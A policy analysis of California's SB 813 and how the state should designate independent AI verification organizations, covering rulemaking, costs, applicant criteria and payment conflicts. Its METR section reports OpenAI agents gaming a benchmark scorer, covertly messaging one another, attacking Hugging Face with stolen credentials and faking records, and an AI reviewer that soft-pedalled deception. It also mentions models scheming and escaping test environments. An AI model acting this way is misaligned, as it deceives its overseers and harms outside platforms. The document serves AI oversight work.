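California's Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires state agencies to adopt regulations through a public process. An agency must publish its proposal and the reasons for it, allow at least 45 days for written comments, and respond to them. The Office of Administrative Law, a separate state office, then checks that the regulation is clear, necessary and within the agency's legal powers. If an agency applies a general rule without following this process, the rule is known as an "underground regulation", and courts can refuse to enforce it.

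SB 813 does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Chamber of Commerce raised the omission in July 2026, when the bill still called for a commission to write safety standards. Assembly committee staff suggested that McNerney tie adoption of the standards to the APA process, but the later amendments did not do so.

The criteria are probably regulations under the APA, whose definition covers any standard of general application that an agency adopts to carry out a law it administers. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court set two requirements: the agency must intend the rule to apply generally, and the rule must implement or interpret the law or govern the agency's procedure. Criteria for every would-be IVO seem to meet both. Under the APA, a later law can override the act's requirements only expressly, and SB 813's instruction to post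 the criteria on a website does not do that.

The APA has no general exception for voluntary programs, which weakens the agency's best reply, that nobody has to become an IVO or hire one. When the Legislature wants to spare a grant program's guidelines from the APA process, it often writes an exemption into the law, which would be unnecessary if voluntary programs were already exempt. SB 813 also affects people who never chose to take part. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in an injury lawsuit, so the agency's choice of standards could matter to someone harmed by an AI system.

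The agency probably has the power to adopt regulations, though this is less certain. The January 2026 version of SB 813 expressly gave the commission that power, and McNerney removed the provision in June, so an opponent could argue that the Legislature meant to withhold it. But Appropriations staff analyzed a later version in August and still expected the state to hire people to take the standards through the APA process. The Office of Administrative Law also accepts implied authority where an agency needs a regulation to carry out a law, and an agency with a duty to write criteria should qualify.

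Skipping the rulemaking process would save several months but leave the criteria open to challenge. A rejected applicant, or a trade association that dislikes the criteria, could ask the Office of Administrative Law to declare them an underground regulation or ask a court to strike them down. If the challenge succeeded, existing IVOs would hold designations based on invalid criteria, and their clients would not know whether the verification they had paid for still counted.

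The governor's deadline of 1 May 2027 leaves little time for formal rulemaking, so the agency may be tempted to skip it. SB 813 takes effect only four months before that date. The comment period and the Office of Administrative Law's review, which can last 30 working days, together take about three months. That leaves about a month to answer comments and make changes, and substantial changes require another 15 days of comment. The agency could instead post the criteria as a formal proposal by 1 May and adopt them during the eight months left before the statutory deadline. Applicants would still get an early view of the likely requirements. They would wait longer for a designation, but it would be more likely to survive in court.

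### Paying for it

SB 813 sets aside no money for the agency's work and gives the agency no power to charge applicants. Earlier versions would have let the Attorney General, and later the commission, recover reasonable costs through fees, but McNerney removed the fee and rulemaking powers in June. The 2025 version of AB 1405 included enrollment fees, which the state could have spent only on running that program.

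Legislative staff produced several cost estimates, and none of them puts a figure on the law that Newsom signed.

| Date | What staff were costing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SB 813, with the Attorney General choosing certifiers | Unknown but "potentially significant" for the Department of Justice, plus possible court costs |
| August 2025 | AB 1405, with a program to enroll AI auditors | $5 million to $10 million a year |
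| Early August 2026 | SB 813, with a commission writing safety standards | Unknown but probably tens of millions of dollars |
| Late August 2026 | SB 813, with the agency designating IVOs | "Unknown" |

The estimate of tens of millions of dollars is the most likely to mislead, because much of it was for turning working groups' advice into safety standards, a job that no longer exists. The Department of Justice's estimate was also for the commission version of the bill. The department expected only minor costs from the Attorney General's seat on the commission, but warned that they would rise to $617,000 in the first year and $1.12 million a year afterward if AB 1709, a separate online safety bill, also passed.

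The estimate is missing because the bill changed after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had acted on it. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) records that it removed "contingency language" from the bill on 13 August and sent the bill to the Rules Committee. McNerney cut the commission 11 days later. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the new version went to a floor vote without returning to an appropriations committee.

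The August 2025 figure for AB 1405 is the best guide to what SB 813 would cost the Government Operations Agency, because the agency supplied it. That figure covered a public enrollment website, a system for complaints about auditors and the management of a fee fund. SB 813 requires none of these and will attract far fewer applicants. But the agency will need people who can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one, and AI companies pay such people very well. A few million dollars a year seems a reasonable guess, depending mainly on how many organizations apply and how thoroughly the agency tests them.

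The agency will probably have to write the first criteria with its existing staff and budget, because the governor's deadline falls two months before California's budget year begins on 1 July. This could lead it to choose fixed requirements over judgment just because they cost less to apply. Checking an applicant's certificate is far cheaper than testing whether the applicant can find a hidden flaw in a model.

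## Who can qualify and what an application contains

Nobody can apply to become an IVO yet, because the agency has not published its application requirements. But SB 813 already settles part of what they must include. According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, every applicant has to submit:

- its qualifications, to demonstrate that it is competent
- enough information to answer the agency's designation criteria
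- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use
- any documents the agency needs to check that the rest is accurate

The law's definition of an AI auditor sets no minimum size and doesn't restrict where an applicant is based, so a team in London could apply on the same terms as one in Oakland. The European Union, by contrast, requires at least 80% of the experts on the scientific panel for its AI Act to come from the EU or its close European partners, The Next Web reported.

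A developer's own safety team cannot become an IVO, because an AI auditor works "on behalf of a third party". That phrase may also exclude people who audit AI without a client, such as university researchers who test models on their own initiative. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis counts one such audit among the successes of AI auditing. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts which offenders will commit more crimes, rated Black people as much riskier than white people even after allowing for their criminal records. The agency could avoid excluding such auditors by accepting any applicant willing to take clients.

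### Showing competence

The best evidence of competence is a past assessment that turned out to be right. Suppose an applicant once reported that hidden text on a web page could make a coding assistant delete its user's files, and the developer confirmed the flaw and another team reproduced it. The agency could learn more from that report than from a list of 50 clients, which would show only that the applicant can sell assessments.

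A report that found nothing wrong is harder to judge, because the product may have been safe or the assessor may have missed something. Published reports are also a skewed sample, since clients often have a say in what is published. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. Evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan that they need to be careful if they want companies to let them back in, according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

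The agency should therefore ask for unpublished reports too, including at least one that the client disliked. Confidentiality agreements may stop applicants from sharing these, so anyone thinking of applying in 2027 would benefit from including an exception for disclosure to the state in the contracts they sign now.

SB 813 counts people an applicant employs or "otherwise" engages, so a small organization can fill gaps with contractors. The agency will want their names, what each did on earlier assessments and how many hours each can give, since even a well-known adviser adds very little by attending two meetings a year.

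### Showing that the methods work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. An applicant that only named well-known benchmarks in the methods part of its application would show almost nothing. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that static benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how AI performs in real use. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns against inferring from a model's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same weakness. A model that does badly on 200 written questions about viruses might still greatly help someone in a laboratory who can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next.

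Trials on planted flaws, like the one the agency could run itself, are much better evidence if an outsider plants the flaws and the applicant reports its false alarms as well as its successes. An applicant could also run its methods on a model that has already caused an incident to see whether they would have given warning.

The "technologies" that applicants must describe presumably include the AI they use to assess other AI. For example, when METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read what about 1,200 agents had written. A version of that model had taken part in the incident, The Next Web reported, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. An applicant that works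 this way should disclose which model it uses and who made it. It should also have people reread a random sample and report how often they disagree with the model.

Applicants have a reason to withhold some of this information, because developers could train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and make the scores unreliable. SB 813 lets an IVO redact its annual reports to protect trade secrets and security, but it has no similar rule for applications. California's public records law exempts some confidential material, though an applicant might not want to rely on an exemption. The agency could ask for a description and a few sample questions, then inspect the full test in person.

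### The minimum criteria

The agency must consider at least these four criteria: whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and stays independent of whoever it assesses.

It is less clear whether an applicant must meet all four. The agency only has to "consider" them, which suggests that it can weigh one against another, but it would struggle to defend designating an organization that plainly failed one. The agency cannot weigh the ban on contingent payment against other factors, because SB 813 prohibits such payment outright.

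| What the agency has to judge | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to assess risk | A past finding that the developer confirmed or another team reproduced | A list of clients |
| Technical staff | Named people, their past work and the hours they can give | Well-known advisers |
| Methods | Error rates from trials on systems with known flaws | Names of popular benchmarks |
| Conflicts of interest | A register of staff investments, and examples of work the applicant turned down | A written policy |
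| Independence | Signed contracts that leave the conclusions to the verifier | A declaration of independence |
| Security | Results of an outside team's attempt to break in, with proof of repairs | A signed confidentiality agreement |

The criteria apply to an AI system or model "in operation", a phrase left over from the June 2026 version of the bill. The more useful reading is that applicants must be able to test a working system, which would rule out organizations that only review paperwork. A model running in a developer's laboratory is also in operation, and limiting the phrase to products already on the market would be odd for a law whose supporters wanted to catch dangers before release.

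The July 2026 version would also have had the state consider whether an applicant could identify reasonably foreseeable risks, verify that a system "will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, and decide whether a system needed monitoring after release. The agency would be right to bring back the monitoring question, because many systems change after launch. Nobody can verify that a system will stay safe, so the agency should be wary of any applicant that claims it can.

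The law's minimum criteria omit security, the last row of the table. SB 813 requires the agency to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides whether to remove an IVO, but not to check an applicant's cybersecurity. The agency should add that check, because an IVO might hold a frontier developer's unreleased model or a description of how to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information. An applicant can support a promise to follow such rules with access logs and deletion records.

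An assessor also has to keep the AI it is testing from escaping the test environment. AI agents attacked business and government websites this year during tests of their hacking ability, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The Governor of California said there had been dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited outside platforms. An applicant that proposes to test hacking ability should have to show the agency how it isolates the model, who watches the test and how quickly they can stop it.

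Some applicants will already have much of the paperwork. FIDO Alliance's *Request for Proposal RFP ISOIEC 17065 Accreditation Consultancy* (2026) shows what one certifier, an industry group for passwordless sign-in, thought it needed to prepare for accreditation. The group wanted a consultant to set up independent review of certification decisions, a way for outsiders to trace those decisions afterward, and secure access to confidential evidence for evaluators. An IVO applicant with records of such procedures could submit them almost unchanged.

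### Who might apply

The organizations below are plausible candidates, but none has applied. Eticas, an algorithm-auditing company, registered its support for SB 813 in July 2026, but that does not commit it to seeking the designation.

METR and Apollo Research have some of the most relevant experience with frontier models. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. That finding would be very strong evidence in an application because it was specific and unwelcome to the client, which disclosed it anyway. Both organizations would need outside specialists to assess products such as medical chatbots.

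Applicants would also have to answer doubts about their independence. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a critic at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organizations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be. SB 813's test of independence is narrower. It mainly covers control, dependence and money, so an evaluator could pass even if it shared many friends and opinions with a company's staff.

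Security testers such as Gray Swan and Irregular can cite actual break-ins. In 2025 Gray Swan and its partners published the results of a public contest in which people tried 1.8 million times to manipulate 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a risk assessment must also estimate how much harm would follow from a broken safeguard, and these companies would need to show that they can do this. Gray Swan also has conflicts of interest to manage. It sells software that protects AI systems from the attacks it tests for, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

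Accounting firms have long experience of tracking their staff's investments, documenting their work and defending it in court, but much less of testing frontier models by attacking them. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 and began selling "Assurance for AI" in Britain in 2025. The agency would want to know how a firm can assess a company whose product it sells.

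Product-testing laboratories such as UL Solutions and TÜV SÜD have accreditations, secure premises and long experience producing repeatable results. But they are used to testing against written limits, and to products that stay the same after testing. A software update can change how an AI system behaves. These laboratories would have to show that they can judge a system with no agreed limits and decide when a change calls for a new assessment.

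Algorithm auditors know the most about the ordinary systems that SB 813 also covers. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to predict whether a woman will suffer further domestic violence. Eticas examined it without inside access, partly by interviewing women it had assessed. BABL AI, an Iowa company, audits hiring software for bias under a New York City law and trains other auditors. Either would probably be a better choice than METR for a résumé-screening program. They would need different staff and much tighter security to assess whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

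Universities employ experts in almost every field an IVO might need, and their researchers are used to publishing unwelcome results. But their testers are often doctoral students, who leave after a few years. Because SB 813 refers to academic institutions, a designation might also go to the whole university rather than the laboratory that does the work. The agency would then have to ask about the university's donors and investments, which may well include AI companies.

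Fathom is a weaker candidate than it was in 2025, when it told Senate staff that it would probably qualify. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a tabletop exercise on how regulators, developers, deployers and verifiers would interact, including in a crisis. The agency could learn from the exercise when writing its requirements, but the signed law calls for expertise in assessing AI systems, which running an exercise about verifiers does not demonstrate.

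### How many evaluators there are

In 2025, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent", complaining in part that the field had no comprehensive standards for audits and no robust rules for auditors' conduct. That complaint was fair, but it is a strange argument against AB 1405, which would have started to set such rules. METR and Apollo were already testing frontier models at the time, so the lack of standards does not mean that nobody can do the work.

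By contrast, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's panel, referred to "thousands of individuals" willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than companies employ or hire for the purpose, as quoted in the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*. Both descriptions can be true. Thousands of people may be able to find a flaw in a chatbot and willing to report it, while very few organizations can keep an unreleased model secure, manage their conflicts of interest and deliver a report on time. SB 813 designates such organizations, though a good one might recruit some of those people.

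Nobody can know how many organizations qualify until the criteria exist. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, but signing it does not demonstrate competence.

Capacity is probably a tighter limit than the number of organizations. METR planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation and needed six, even with an AI model reading the agents' more than 70,000 messages. At 30 seconds a message, one person would have needed over 14 working weeks to read them. Sean O hEigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told reporters that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

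Demand for evaluators is also growing. After this year's incidents, the heads of leading AI companies committed to independent evaluations, and Illinois now requires annual audits of large frontier developers. *Trust but Verify* concluded that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. If the Legislature acts quickly on the agency's November recommendations, evaluators may have much less time.

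New verification organizations would have to compete with other employers for staff. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These three work on policy, and AI companies want the skills of model testers even more.

### An invented application

Suppose Juniper Street Labs, an imaginary Sacramento company with 11 employees, applies in the summer of 2027 to assess the cybersecurity and biological risks of AI models.

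| What the agency checks | What Juniper Street submits | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to assess risk | Three reports on hacking risks, one describing a flaw that the developer confirmed and fixed | Pass for cybersecurity |
| Technical staff | Seven full-time security testers, and a biology professor available "as needed" | Pass for cybersecurity, fail for biology |
| Methods | A trial in which testers found 14 of 20 planted flaws and reported 3 that did not exist | More evidence needed |
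| Conflicts of interest | A founder who owns shares in a frontier developer and promises to stay out of its assessments | More evidence needed |
| Payment | A contract that pays $50,000 extra if the report supports releasing the model | Fail |
| Independence | Contracts that let clients correct facts but not change conclusions | Pass |
| Security | An outside test that found two serious weaknesses, one of which the company has fixed | More evidence needed |

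In the trial, Juniper Street found 14 of the 20 planted flaws (70%), and 14 of its 17 reports were correct. With so few flaws, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The company's own staff also planted the flaws, in the same office where their colleagues looked for them. A larger trial, with an outsider planting the flaws, would be far more convincing.

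The founder's shares need not disqualify the company, because SB 813 allows a verifier to have conflicts of interest if it identifies and manages them. In a company of 11, though, a founder who stays out of an assessment may still influence it. The agency should ask who would sign the report in the founder's place and whether that person could lose their job over it. It would be simpler for the founder to sell the shares.

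The $50,000 bonus breaks the ban on contingent payment, and no strength elsewhere in the application can make up for that. A bonus for finishing by a certain date would be lawful if Juniper Street earned it whatever the report concluded. The company could fix the contract in an afternoon if its client agreed, and could probably repair the remaining security weakness within weeks. Qualifying in biology would take longer because the professor has never assessed an AI model. Juniper Street would have to build a record in that field almost from nothing or drop it from the application.

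If the agency limits designations by subject, it could approve Juniper Street for cybersecurity once the company has changed the contract, fixed the security weakness, resolved the issue with the shares and repeated the trial. Without such limits, the agency might have to reject a competent security team for knowing too little biology. SB 813 sets no deadline for decisions on applications and no procedure for correcting an application or appealing a decision. The agency's application requirements should include a deadline and both procedures. Otherwise, a company like Juniper Street could wait months to learn that it had failed over one contract clause.

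## How a verifier stays independent of the company that pays it

SB 813 lets an AI company choose and pay the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses it. Under Section 8898.1, as reproduced by GovBuddy, an IVO may charge the assessed party "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make payment or its amount depend on what the assessment finds. The IVO must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company or its affiliates, and it must be free of the company's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations.

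The ban on contingent payment covers indirect incentives as well as open bonuses for favorable findings. If a contract withholds the last third of the fee until the developer "accepts" the report, and the developer can refuse a report it dislikes, that third depends on the result. Payment also depends on the result if the developer can read the interim findings, cancel, and pay nothing for the work already done, or if it promises a second contract if the model does well. A verifier can avoid most of these problems by billing for time worked or by collecting the whole fee before it hands over its findings.

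Limiting an IVO's fees to market rates should stop a company from buying goodwill by overpaying. The limit will be hard to apply at first, because few organizations sell assessments of frontier models and their prices are rarely public. The agency could ask an IVO for its timesheets and the hourly rates it charges other clients.

SB 813 does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one company, because the final text omits the August bar on financial dependence. An IVO must still ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, and the law leaves the agency to decide how that applies to an IVO with one very large client.

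### Stricter rules for compliance auditors

AB 1405, the companion law on compliance audits, is more specific about conflicts of interest. Its text is in CalMatters' record of AB 1405.

| Question | IVO under SB 813 | Registered auditor under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| May it take a fee from the company? | Yes, at reasonable market rates | Yes, if the fee is reasonable |
| May the fee depend on the result? | No | Almost certainly not, though no clause mentions such fees |
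| May it review its own earlier work? | No specific rule | No |
| May it use the company's former staff? | No specific rule | Not within 12 months of their leaving, if they had a material role in what it is auditing |
| May its staff look for a job at the company? | No specific rule | Not while they are working on the audit |
| May it own shares in the company? | Only if it manages the conflict | Not if the shares would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |

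Under AB 1405, an auditor that helped a developer write its framework for managing catastrophic risks could not later audit that framework. No specific clause of SB 813 prohibits an IVO from writing a developer's framework and assessing it months later, although the IVO would have trouble showing that it had managed the conflict of interest.

The rule on job-seeking was stricter in the 2025 version of AB 1405, which barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, according to an Assembly committee analysis. Under the enacted law, a tester can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, and one who hopes to do so has a reason to be lenient during it. The 12-month ban had a drawback too, because verifiers already struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and some good testers would not take a job that ruled out their most likely next employers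 for a year.

Licensed accountants may follow their profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's list. Those rules forbid contingent fees for this kind of work.

AB 1405's restrictions cover compliance audits, so none of them apply to an IVO that only assesses risk. The agency could copy them into its criteria for IVOs, and it has good reason to, because SB 813 requires it to align those criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The rule against reviewing one's own work would be the most valuable, because many of the likely applicants also sell advice or security software.

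### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of a two-year experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative.

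They divided 473 factories at random. In one group, 240 factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
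- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it did not. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from removing dishonest auditors.

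Factories in the new arrangement also cut their pollution, by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. Presumably, finding a friendly auditor was no longer cheaper than cleaning up.

The main limitation is that the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Random assignment might have produced most of the effect, or it might have done little without the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

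AI verifiers have the same motive, because a developer that picks and pays its verifier can also drop it. Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but no instrument measures how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon. A second team could still rerun the same 500 attempts to get past the safeguards on the same version of a model, and at least check whether the first team reported its results accurately.

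SB 813 might rule out the accuracy bonus, which rewards a verifier for being right, whatever it finds, and which served the public interest in Gujarat. The bill bars an IVO from accepting terms that tie its pay to "the results of their assessment", and a strict reader could say that an accuracy bonus does this. The sensible reading is that the clause forbids rewards for a particular conclusion, not for accuracy. The agency should settle this in its criteria if it wants anyone to try such bonuses.

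### Garages that fail fewer cars

Competition can make inspectors more lenient when their customers want to pass. In many American states, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

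*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found a similar pattern in California's own inspection program, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Both studies used ordinary inspection records, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment. Their results still agree with it, even though a garage that fails one driver loses only a small fee. A verifier that fails a frontier developer could lose a large part of its income.

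AI verifiers might behave better than the garages for two reasons. First, New York restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers, whereas IVOs can compete on price and skill. Second, some developers want a strict assessment, while hardly any driver wants a strict emissions test. A company trying to find a flaw before criminals do gains nothing from a verifier that misses it. But if a company mainly wants a report to show its customers, it is in much the same position as the driver. SB 813 covers both kinds of company, and the agency has no easy way to tell which kind has hired an IVO.

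The example of the garages also complicates the argument about how many IVOs the agency should approve. A shortage of IVOs would raise prices, but a developer with only two qualified ones to choose from would find it harder to shop around for leniency.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

A verifier can depend on a company without taking its money. The 2026 investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is the clearest example so far, largely because the investigators were open about their dependence.

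In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them did.

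Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had not earned, so they tried to learn how to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked.

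On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's usual policy, but accepted free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol that they estimated were worth about $400,000. Perrigo (2026) reported the estimate in TIME, in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, along with the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

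The tool was OpenAI's, and OpenAI supplied the computing but did not pay the investigators' wages. The Next Web therefore overstated OpenAI's funding role when it concluded that the tool, the subject and the funder were all the same company.

#### Time, records and scope

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Semafor compared the combined length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels.

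METR substantially revised and expanded its report after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and giving them the fuller records, but the investigators had no right to return. If OpenAI had stopped at the planned two days, the public account would have relied on a much smaller set of records that the company had chosen.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. They covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company had responded properly. It also ended the review period on 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

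Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why OpenAI had set such limits on the investigation's scope, and why the investigators could not use the internal model that was mainly responsible. METR explained that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The limits on scope are harder to defend, because an investigator can answer seven questions honestly even if the list leaves out the most embarrassing one.

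#### An OpenAI model as the reader

The investigators relied on Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. In June, METR (2026) had reported that it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it tested with the same setup.

Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. It missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and it described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol look again, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the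 other agents had approved the plan.

The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also experimented with faking entries in their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, all small and obvious.

Using a rival company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. In future investigations, it might be better to have a second model with downloadable weights summarize the same records on the assessed company's own machines. Even a model weaker than Sol could be useful, because people could concentrate on the passages where the two summaries disagreed.

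#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 of the more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report pointed out. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

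METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stood by their main conclusions.

So the investigators felt some of the pressure of a paid auditor, although OpenAI had not paid them, because they could lose access. Donations let a verifier turn down a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

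SB 813's independence rule may not allow an investigation like this one. The payment rule is not an obstacle, but the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, on records that OpenAI supplied, with OpenAI's model, and someone could call that operational dependence. If the agency took that view, it would rule out almost every inside assessment of a frontier model. The agency would do better to forbid only dependence that extends beyond the assessment, such as shared staff, or computing that the verifier needs for its work with other clients.

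### A client worth 40% of income

Suppose Larkspur Assessment, another imaginary company, earns $6 million a year as an IVO. One frontier developer pays $2.4 million of that, or 40%. Larkspur has 27 employees, who cost $200,000 each, so it spends $5.4 million and keeps $600,000. All its fees are fixed in advance.

In October, Larkspur's testers find that the developer's new model helps with a type of cyberattack that its safeguards are supposed to stop. The developer's contract is up for renewal in January. Without it, Larkspur would have $3.6 million a year, enough to pay 18 people, so nine would lose their jobs.

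Larkspur's managers think a harsh report would raise the chance of the developer leaving from 10% to 40%. The report would therefore cost Larkspur an average of 30% of $2.4 million, or $720,000, in yearly income. Larkspur's lawful contract puts more than 14 times as much money at stake as Juniper Street's unlawful $50,000 bonus.

Money could influence Larkspur's review without anyone there lying. The testers could call the flaw "moderate", decide against another two weeks of tests, or accept the developer's assurance that a fix is on the way. Each decision might be reasonable in another case, so an official reading the file later would struggle to prove that money had played a part.

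To protect its independence, Larkspur can have someone whose pay does not depend on the account sign the report, ask another verifier to review the finding before the developer sees it, and look for more clients. But a manager who approves a harsh report will still know which nine colleagues are likely to lose their jobs if the developer leaves.

### Other ways to choose and pay a verifier

| Remedy | What it would change for Larkspur | Who could introduce it |
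|---|---|---|
| Revenue cap | It could not rely on one client for 40% of its income | The agency, with some legal risk |
| Rotation | It would have to give up the client after a fixed number of years | The agency, with some legal risk |
| Random assignment | The developer could not choose or drop it | The Legislature, or developers by agreement |
| Pooled or public funding | Its fee would come from a fund | The Legislature, or developers and donors by agreement |
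| Publication rights | The developer could not suppress or soften the finding | The agency |

A revenue cap deals with Larkspur's problem most directly. The international ethics code for accountants has a similar rule. When a large public client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must add safeguards, including an outside review, and it must normally resign after five such years in a row. To get down to 15% with its other income unchanged, Larkspur would have to cut the developer's fees from $2.4 million to about $635,000. To keep the whole $2.4 million, it would have to increase its other income from $3.6 million to $13.6 million.

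Neither is realistic for a small verifier of frontier models. Even if all its clients were the same size, it would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there are not many frontier developers. A strict cap would favor big accounting firms. For them, $2.4 million is a tiny share of revenue, but they may sell the same developer much larger consulting contracts, so a cap would have to count that income too. An opponent could also argue that lawmakers rejected a cap when they deleted the bar on financial dependence. It would be easier to meet and defend a rule requiring an IVO to disclose any client above 15% and get an outside review of its reports on that client.

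Rotating verifiers protects their independence mainly near the end of their terms. If Larkspur had to give up the developer after five years, it would still have four renewals to protect in the first year, and would have none left only in the fifth. It would also leave just when it knew the developer's systems best. US rules for public companies require the lead audit partner to rotate every five years but let the firm stay. A similar rule would do little here, because Larkspur would keep the income. And if only three IVOs can assess biological risks, a developer will soon return to its first one.

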